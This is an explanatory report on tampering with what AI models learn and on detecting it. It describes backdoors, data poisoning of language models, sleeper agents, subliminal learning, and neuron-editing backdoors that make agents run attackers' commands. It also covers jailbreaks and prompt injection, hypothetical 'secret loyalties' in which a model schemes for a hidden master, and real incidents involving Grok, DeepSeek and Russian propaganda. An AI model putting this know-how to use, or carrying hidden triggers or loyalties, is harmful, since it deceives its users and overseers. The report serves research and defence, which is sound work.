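# Tampering with what AI systems have learned, and whether it can be detected

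## What does it mean to tamper with an AI system's learned behaviour?

A chatbot or an image classifier learns most of its behaviour from training examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Tampering with learned behaviour means interfering with what training produces so that the system acts as an attacker wishes in some situations, while the computers and software around it stay unchanged. The best-known form is the *backdoor*, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. Some researchers call this a "trojan".

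Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), at New York University, first demonstrated this kind of tampering in *BadNets*, using small networks that classify images. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on the problem called TrojAI. In their summary of the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe how the field moved in those years from traffic signs to large language models, and they call the state of language model security a crisis.

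### How training sets the weights

A language model consists of weights and code, as Microsoft put it when it published research on a backdoor scanner in February 2026. The *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. The code uses the weights to turn an input into an output. It is fairly generic and will run an intact copy of a model or a corrupted one.

Gu and colleagues describe a simple network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds further learned numbers called biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ to the result. In symbols, *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ), where *a*₀ is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. The final output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label.

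Training starts from examples with known answers. A *loss function* measures how far the network's outputs fall from those answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. Developers don't choose the individual weights, and they don't know whether the result is the best one available, since finding the best weights is in general computationally intractable. They therefore judge a network by its accuracy on a *validation set*, which consists of examples they kept out of training. That test covers only the inputs in the set.

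*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, describes the usual stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public internet. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training from those weights on a smaller, more carefully selected set, such as good answers written by people. Often a further round adjusts the model based on people's preferences between answers. Companies also use fine-tuning to adapt somebody else's model to their own purposes. This is far cheaper than starting from nothing, and the company inherits whatever the original weights contain.

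In an ordinary program, an instruction to treat certain stop signs as speed limits would be a line of code that a reviewer could read and understand. A trained network has no such line. A single weight affects the response to many inputs, and its effect depends on all the other weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) base their argument on this difference in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They argue that security tools can flag a change to code, but the effect of a few corrupted training examples is spread through the model's learned behaviour.

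Weights can be read to some extent. In one of their tampered traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of artificial neurons that became active only when the attacker's signal was in the picture. But they found them by comparing the network's internal activity on pictures with and without the signal, which an inspector who does not know the signal cannot do.

### The stop sign

The BadNets experiments assume a customer who cannot afford to train a network. The customer sends a design and some training data to a contractor, and accepts the weights that come back if their accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed figure. A dishonest contractor must supply weights that reach this accuracy but give a different output from honestly trained weights on any input with some secret property. That property is the *trigger*, the input or condition that sets off a backdoor.

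Gu and colleagues took the role of the contractor, who could train the network in any way but could not change its design. They used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and the planted behaviour was to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They tried three stickers, and the networks mislabelled 90.3%, 93.7% and 94.2% of the stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. These percentages are *attack success rates*, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

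On clean inputs (pictures with no sticker), the tampered networks averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honest network. A customer looking at the average would have noticed little or nothing. But the average hides a drop on ordinary speed-limit signs, where the honest network was right 88.3% of the time and the tampered ones 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7%. A customer with an honest network for comparison might well have asked about that drop, but the customer in the scenario has only a target figure.

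Success rates also need a baseline, because a sticker on a sign causes some errors in any network. In a variant of the attack where the trigger could produce any wrong label, the sticker cut the untampered network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the tampered network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the tampered network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence of how reliably the attack would work on a road, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to digitally edited images.

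Their last experiment tested whether the tampering would survive retraining. They took a tampered US network and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. Compared with a network retrained the same way from an untampered original, the new network did slightly better on clean signs (74.9% against 72.7%) and clearly worse on signs with stickers (61.6% against 70.2%). The effect was much weaker than before, but it had carried over from the US network, since nobody had tampered with the Swedish training data.

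A trigger can look normal in its surroundings. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Such patches already exist, so the attacker only needs to arrange for one to be present at the right time.

### Integrity, and the ways to attack it

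Information security traditionally protects three properties. *Confidentiality* means that secrets are not disclosed, *integrity* means that data and systems are authentic and uncorrupted, and *availability* means that they keep running. Theft of a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and a data-centre outage breaches availability. A backdoor breaches integrity, even if the model has never been stolen. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. They think integrity has been neglected compared with the other two, because companies already prevent outages to avoid losing money, and the research organisation RAND has a framework for defending against weight theft, but there is no equivalent for integrity.

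Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage and subversion. *Sabotage* makes a model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run. NIST's guide classifies most damage of this kind under availability, so the same attack can appear under different headings. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because performance tests are designed to measure what it harms. In an earlier essay, however, Banerjee notes that some attacks could hurt a model's real work without changing its benchmark scores, and that even a visible drop may not reveal where it came from.

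*Subversion* makes the model serve the attacker, and the report distinguishes three types. The mildest is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. It needs no secret trigger, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics, although agreeing on what counts as neutral is harder. A *targeted output shift*, a planted change in a model's answers on a chosen subject, also needs no trigger. But the subject might be as narrow as one company or one minor official, and an evaluator who never asks about it will miss the change.

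Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay inactive throughout an evaluation. But an attacker has to trade reach against concealment, which Banerjee illustrates with a coding assistant that writes insecure code. A backdoor triggered by every American codebase would affect a lot of code, but he thinks somebody would quite plausibly notice it in testing before release. One triggered only by an obscure string is easier to hide, but it affects only code that contains the string. Banerjee is unsure how worrying basic backdoors are.

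The gravest type is the *secret loyalty*, a planted disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests while hiding this from the developer and users. Such a model would need no trigger, since it would work out when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne think the difference between a secret loyalty and a backdoor lies mainly in the model's capability, since the same corrupted data might produce a crude bias in a weak model and a scheming agent in a strong one. They judged that models at the time lacked the necessary awareness and agency but might soon acquire them. Banerjee says the danger depends on two assumptions, that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition and that it is difficult to prove afterwards that the disposition is there. He finds both plausible but says he is fairly uncertain. Researchers have begun to test the second assumption.

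### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Several better-known attacks can produce the same misbehaviour in a model that nobody has tampered with.

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to exploit a mistake the model already makes. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers designed stickers that led a network nobody had tampered with to misclassify a stop sign. A driver would see no difference between this attack and a backdoor triggered by a sticker. But the researchers had to find a pattern that fooled the network, whereas a dishonest contractor can choose almost any sticker and train the network to respond to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models", and they expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody fixed those bugs, because neural networks are meant to treat inputs with particular properties differently.

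*Jailbreaks* and *prompt injection* are attacks through the text that a language model receives. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the developer's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will process on someone else's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues trace many such weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. These attacks don't change the model's weights, and their effect ends once the hostile text is removed. A backdoor, by contrast, is present in every copy of the model. It can still look like a jailbreak from outside, because the planted behaviour may be to drop the safety restrictions, which lets anyone who knows the trigger use it as a jailbreak.

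An attacker can also hide malicious code in a model file, so that loading the model runs it. Microsoft treats this as a familiar problem, and malware scanners are the first line of defence. But a file can pass a malware scan and still contain a poisoned model, because a backdoor in the weights only changes numbers and adds no foreign program for a scanner to recognise. *Architecture backdoors*, which Reese and colleagues describe as malicious changes to the model's structure, involve neither ordinary malware nor altered weights.

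### What "detection" can mean

A claim that a method "detects backdoors" may refer to any of several tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

One task is to decide whether a model was tampered with. A detector takes a model and outputs yes or no, perhaps with a probability. In most rounds of the TrojAI competition, contestants submitted detectors of this kind, and the organisers ran them on a mixture of clean and tampered models. The natural measure of error is the *false-positive rate*, here the share of clean models that the detector wrongly flags.

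Deciding whether a particular input is a trigger is a separate task, done while the system is in use. The defender may know nothing about the model in general and only wants to stop the next bad request. False positives here are harmless inputs that get blocked, and there can be far more of them. A one per cent false positive rate means wrongly rejecting one model in a hundred downloads, but for a service with a million requests a day it means wrongly blocking ten thousand requests daily.

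*Trigger inversion* means working back from a model to an input that sets off its backdoor. Investigators often use it to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. Neural Cleanse, an early defence for image classifiers, does this by reconstructing a candidate trigger for each possible label and comparing the candidates. Reese and colleagues rate inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme, though it takes a lot of computation. It is complicated by what they call "natural" trojans. Models learn shortcuts from their training data without an attacker's involvement, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an outsider can exploit some of these shortcuts much like a planted trigger. An inversion method may therefore recover an input that reliably changes the model's output but that nobody planted. That flaw still matters to the model's user, but there is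 no culprit for an investigator to find.

Removing the behaviour is a separate task from detecting it, though people often confuse the two. TrojAI took up removal in its second phase because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. A defender who has found a trigger can train the model to ignore it, but Reese and colleagues report that nobody has yet solved how to remove the behaviour completely without damaging normal performance, and that nobody can be certain a model is clean after an attempted repair. Removal does not strictly require detection, since a cautious user could apply the same treatment to every incoming model, whether or not it has been tampered with. Reese and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that this might avoid some of the difficulty of detecting backdoors.

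### Black-box and white-box access

A defender's options depend on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, they can only send it inputs and read its outputs, like nearly everyone who uses a commercial chatbot. With *white-box access*, they can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights.

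An auditor with black-box access can only try inputs and observe the outputs, and a language model has too many possible inputs to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 text fragments, a typical order of magnitude, allows 125 trillion sequences of just three fragments, and testing them all at a million queries a second would take about four years. The search is shorter if the backdoor also responds to inputs close to its trigger, but the auditor still has to recognise the planted behaviour when it appears. That is easy if the model starts producing gibberish and much harder if it writes slightly insecure code.

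White-box access allows other methods, including statistical comparison of weights and the study of internal activity. Microsoft's scanner is of this kind. It requires the model files, so it does not work on a model that customers can reach only through an online interface. A defender who has the weights may still lack the training data, or a *reference model*, a copy or close relative believed to be untampered, to compare with the suspect model. TrojAI started from the assumption that a defender might have little or no access to the training data, since so many organisations get their models from outside suppliers. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference sets available, and that it degraded badly on large ones. The files an auditor examines may also differ from what is running in the data centre, where an attacker could have swapped in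 other weights. Signed model files are the usual safeguard against this.

The same two terms describe attackers, with a slightly different meaning. For Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, while a black-box attacker has little beyond the ability to send queries. The attacker's access can differ from the defender's. In the stop-sign experiment, the contractor controlled the entire training process, and the customer received all the weights but only measured their accuracy.

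## How much access does an attacker need?

Few people who want to tamper with a large language model have as much control as the stop-sign contractor, and some attacks need far less. An outsider can publish text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. A supplier can slip examples into a fine-tuning set, or publish a tampered model for others to build on. An employee with the right permissions can edit the data or the weights directly. The type of attack also affects what the defender can examine. A developer who trains on poisoned web pages at least has a copy of them, while a company that downloads a tampered model usually has little besides the weights.

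### Text on the public web

*Data poisoning* means changing a model's behaviour by placing chosen examples in its training data. An attacker can poison pre-training data without breaking into any system, because developers collect much of their text from the public internet. The attacker has to get documents into that collection and past the developer's filters, but doesn't see the rest of the data or the model's design, and can't control the training that follows. The developer can in principle see all of this, including the poisoned documents, but there is too much text for anyone to read.

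Researchers used to measure these attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, which made large models look fairly safe. If a developer trains on ten trillion *tokens* (the text fragments that a model processes), 0.1% of the data is ten billion tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data is the right measure of how much access an attacker needs. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In the main comparison they gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned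 documents into the training text, regardless of the model's size.

The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The larger models' extra clean text made no clear difference. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

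The planted behaviour was modest, as the model only had to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by *perplexity*, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. In the models poisoned with 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

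They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened it. Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size. Their claim goes further than the 250-document experiment, which tested models only up to 13 billion parameters and planted very simple behaviour.

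### A more dangerous behaviour

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), at Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tried something closer to a real attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models of the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave each model the usual later training, with clean data throughout: fine-tuning on good examples, training on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks. This made each model an *agent*, here meaning a model that writes commands for a computer to execute. The planted behaviour was to write a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

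They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would encounter it. The other was ordinary text that could turn up in a user's request without the attacker's help. The ordinary text worked far better, with a success rate of 92.7% for the largest model.

For that figure, the researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of nearly 1,000 triggered requests and counted a request as a success if any of the 32 outputs contained the command. A single run produced the command less often, 50.9% of the time on average. The table gives both measures at the end of training, for the more effective of the two styles of poisoned document tested.

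| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text: any of 32 runs | Ordinary text: single run | Rare string: any of 32 runs | Rare string: single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two measures can be far apart. If every request had the same chance *p* of producing the command in one run, the share with at least one success in 32 runs would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³², so a *p* of only about 8% would give 92.7%. In fact the requests were not all alike. About 7% of them never produced the command in 32 tries, which would be almost impossible if every request had a 50% chance each time.

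Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for judging whether the attacker eventually gets in. The single-run figure is more useful for predicting what will happen the next time the trigger appears, though it is an average over three trainings of the model, with results from 37.2% to 61.8%. Both figures count commands that the model wrote, because the researchers searched the output for the command and did not run it. Using a second language model as a judge, they estimated that 98.5% of a sample of these commands would have worked as written.

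Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned agents never wrote the malicious command on a standard set of requests without the trigger, and they wrote it in at most 0.06% of outputs on the researchers' own test tasks with the trigger removed. The poisoned models did about as well as an unpoisoned one on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. Later clean training did not remove the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues had already found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors planted by fine-tuning could survive safety training, but here the attacker had altered only the pre-training text.

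The success rate rose with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test this. Their largest model is far smaller than commercial ones, so the trend is a reason to worry about frontier models but doesn't show how vulnerable they are.

### A fixed count or a share of the data?

In the Hu experiments, 0.1% of the text is roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The two studies examined different questions, so their results don't contradict each other.

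Souly and colleagues planted gibberish and looked for it as soon as pre-training ended, whereas Hu and colleagues planted a specific command and tested for it after three more rounds of clean training, on topics that the poisoned documents had not covered. It would be surprising if both attacks needed the same amount of poison. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviour would need more data, and the later study provides some evidence that it would. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs across all three model sizes, and none of the finished agents produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced it at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of individual tries.

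The main Hu results also don't show that the share matters more than the count. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was the same number of documents each time. Separating the two requires holding the number of poisoned documents fixed and varying the amount of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did. A few of the smaller Hu runs come close to this, but each ran only once, and the results are very noisy. For example, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string, but none of the three models of that size with ten times as many got above 9.4%.

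The number of documents therefore seems the better measure for simple behaviours, but 250 is not a general threshold. It is still unknown whether planting a malicious command in much larger models would also take a near-constant number. The answer matters a great deal to an outsider. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used public training collection. By that estimate, an outsider might be able to poison even 0.1% of the training data, though that would be far easier to notice than 250 web pages.

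### Fine-tuning data

An attacker who wants to poison fine-tuning data needs access to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate one, though they note that researchers have studied this route less. Companies that adapt an existing model may also use datasets published by strangers. Microsoft's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both lead coding agents to run malicious code. Neither attack requires access to the original developer.

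Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service.

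A fine-tuning dataset may be small enough for people, or another model, to check every example, which puts the defender in a better position than with web text. Fine-tuning data should therefore be the easiest route to police, provided that harmful examples look harmful.

### Why inspecting the data may miss the attack

Training-data filters normally judge each document by its content. When a few hundred poisoned documents are enough for an attack, a filter has to catch nearly all of them, even if they look suspicious. Hu and colleagues add that their more effective documents read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter that searches for odd strings or transcripts of bad behaviour will find little.

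*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a harder case because the data's content is harmless. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it generate something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on those lists. The student sometimes picks up the trait and starts praising cats, although no example mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model.

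A human reviewer could study the numbers closely and find no reference to cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, which suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights rather than any meaning a reader could recover. Needing the same starting weights also limits the attack. An attacker can easily meet this requirement if anyone can download the model's weights, but an outsider would find it much harder with a company's private model.

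The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did see a trait pass to a student when they trained all of its weights, but in most of those runs the trait disappeared as training continued.

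Clarke and colleagues also found that a defender can train a model on a suspicious batch of data and still miss the tampering. They took 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher told to answer only in German, all generated for requests that contained a particular user name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German, so a defender who tested them separately would have judged them harmless. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, generated without the German instruction for requests that lacked the name. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared, and never when it did not.

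Longer training does not explain this, because a student trained on the poisoned lists for as many steps still never used German. Clarke and colleagues propose a statistical explanation. The task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training cannot separate their effects. It tends to tie the planted trait to the task, which takes a smaller change to the model. The trait then never shows in ordinary conversation, which does not involve that task. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, so the name becomes the better predictor of the trait.

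The same thing happened in a small image classifier, without a teacher model or subliminal learning. When trained on the poisoned data alone, the network gave the attacker's label to 9.8% of test digits that carried the trigger and belonged to classes the attacker had never poisoned. Adding clean examples raised this to 60.5%. The result is surprising because Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, and in other studies it weakened the poison. The language models in the new experiments were small and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves, so it is unclear how often the effect would arise in practice. Still, it shows that a defender cannot always establish that a dataset is safe by examining it separately from the rest of the training data.

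Filters still stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for others. But when the content shows no sign of tampering, the defender has to rely on *provenance*, the record of where data came from and who changed it. For subliminal learning, the important thing to record would be which model generated the text. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing data from several sources, though they have not tested this.

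### Downloaded models and adapters

Many organisations skip most of the training and start from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights. Others download an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how a particular base model behaves. Whoever publishes the file can tamper with it as freely as the stop-sign contractor could, and only has to persuade somebody to use it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on public sites such as Hugging Face among the ways a backdoor can reach an agent. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), another survey, a backdoor in a pretrained model can persist when a customer adapts the model to a new task, much as the stop-sign backdoor partly carried over to Swedish signs.

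The publisher may not need to train anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone able to edit a capable agent's weights could plant a backdoor by changing fewer than ten of its artificial neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent execute an attacker's command when a trigger appears. It requires no retraining, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, so there is no poisoned dataset to find.

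The defender has white-box access to the downloaded file but rarely knows what data the model was trained on. White-box access may be enough to catch crude edits. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous weights in its own attack, and other researchers have built scanners for tampered adapters. A change confined to a few neurons is probably easier to spot than the effect of poisoned training, which spreads across many weights, so catching crude edits is only weak evidence that a defender could detect poisoning.

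Customers can also check that a file is the one the publisher released by using a digital signature or a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file. But these checks will still pass if the publisher is dishonest or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. *Agents of Chaos* makes the same point about provenance tools in general, which improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely.

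### Insiders

An employee of the developer, or an outsider using an employee's stolen account, may be able to add examples to the training data, edit the weights, and replace the finished model. How much the defender can see depends on which records the developer keeps and whether the attacker can alter them.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, compares three levels of security. At the highest, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits the model after training, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Staff can filter the data before training and return to it if the audit finds something odd. At the middle level there is no such record, so an insider can add examples that auditors will never see, and the auditors can examine only the model. At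 the lowest, the company can't prevent swaps either, and even a perfect audit is of limited use.

Forethought suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were at this lowest level. This is an informed guess, since Forethought calls its note rough and offers no survey of company practice. If it is right, an insider's easiest attack would be to swap in an unaudited model rather than poison the data. Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, consider poisoned pre-training and fine-tuning data the main routes of attack and give the others lower priority. The difference depends partly on which attacker one has in mind, because only someone with access inside the company can swap its models, and that person has little reason to spend months planting poisoned data on the web.

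Insiders can also learn how the company's filters and audits work, and test poisoned data against them before using it. Forethought therefore suggests limiting which employees know the details. It also worries that an insider with access to a model midway through training could use it to produce innocent-looking data with improved versions of subliminal learning. It proposes that the company track and vet the origin of any data generated during training before accepting it.

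## Has this happened to AI systems in use?

An insider has already tampered with a chatbot in public use, though without changing its weights. On 14 May 2025 Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one such reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI then said that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

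xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had blamed a similar incident in February on an unauthorised change too, and The Decoder (2025) noted that it has since published the prompts. xAI's own statement is the only evidence for most of this, and it leaves the culprit's name and motive out. Still, it gives a time, a place and an effect, and the company could undo the damage by deleting some text. No suspected case of tampering with a model's weights has documentation this good.

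### Jailbreak text and DeepSeek R1

The best-known claim that somebody poisoned a commercial model is in *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks, had posted a collection of them covering more than 25 models on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its restrictions when a user asked it to behave like the models Pliny had "liberated". R1 had no live internet connection at the time, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it had learned the jailbreaks from the GitHub collection during training. They add that Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, had predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

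Figueroa and Pliny showed that one request worked. R1 had evidently learned something about Pliny, but it could have learned this elsewhere on the web, where plenty of people discuss Pliny's jailbreaks. The request may also have worked without Pliny's name, since asking a model to play an unrestricted character is an old jailbreak. If R1 refused the same request with an invented name, that would suggest that Pliny's name made the difference. Figueroa and Pliny report no such comparison, and no statement from DeepSeek about its training data. The confirmation they list is a post by Figueroa on X.

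The missing internet connection matters because a chatbot with web search can produce the same effect without any poisoning. When Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen model to recite obscene lyrics, some observers called that training-data poisoning as well. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that the model had searched the web and found Pliny's page, which makes it a case of indirect prompt injection.

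Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. In his own essay, Banerjee is more careful about a similar weakness in Grok 4. xAI had trained that model on posts from X, many of them containing Pliny's jailbreaks, and a prompt with Pliny's name was enough to remove its safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent, and he knows of no evidence that Pliny has been deliberately poisoning public repositories. Both cases came to light because the trick was public from the start. The most likely explanation for both is that the models learned a real weakness from text that Pliny had published for people to use. If so, there is a different reason to worry, because a working trigger can end up in a commercial model without anybody planning it.

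### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The intent behind Russian propaganda is much clearer than its effect on chatbots. The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers. A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) brought that finding to a wide audience.

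A chatbot can pick up a false claim in training, which changes the model's weights, or through a web search while answering a question. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a technology journalist who, in February 2026, posted a fake article naming himself the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Within about 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim as fact and citing his page. Although the title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the article through search, because developers don't retrain their models overnight.

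Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested the Pravda claim on four popular chatbots, all connected to search engines. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these (5%) supported the disinformation. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of which came from Microsoft's Copilot. Most of the 34 treated the disinformation as disputed or false, and four used a Pravda link to support it.

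The citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure details that no mainstream outlet had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable information is so scarce that a search returns whatever exists. A campaign that targeted obscure subjects would produce the same pattern. They argue that the network isn't doing this, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their argument is reasonable, but the study was small, took place on a single day, and used chatbots that could search. Neither it nor NewsGuard's report can show what is in the models' weights. Finding that out would require asking the questions with search switched off, ideally of models trained before and after the network grew. Banerjee looked for good evidence that Pravda articles had entered training data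 and changed a model's behaviour, and found none.

The evidence of intent grew in June 2026, when Bloomberg obtained leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the files describe a plan for imitation Wikipedias, news sites and fake think tanks to influence both AI chatbots' answers and people's opinions. According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, the company claimed in one document that 200,000 web pages for a German campaign already existed, and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. These are a contractor's plans and claims about its own work, and Alyukov and colleagues point out that the people behind such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

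Later tests found more repetition than the 5% found in 2025. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the research organisation Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet. In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the figure was about 70% of 128 answers from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. That study chose subjects on which it had already established a data void, so the 70% does not estimate what ordinary users see. Both organisations mainly describe models finding the material through search. The propaganda is reaching users, but there is still no good evidence that it reaches them through the models' weights.

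### Insecure code from DeepSeek

The security company CrowdStrike measured a fault in a model's behaviour but has no evidence that anybody intended it. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks. They wrote 121 versions of the system prompt, with different phrases about who the code was for, and ran each combination of task and prompt five times. A second language model scored the code for security and was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored. With no added phrase, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

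CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the difference. This was a sensible precaution, because *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China differed from those of other models, while answers from the version hosted by Amazon did not.

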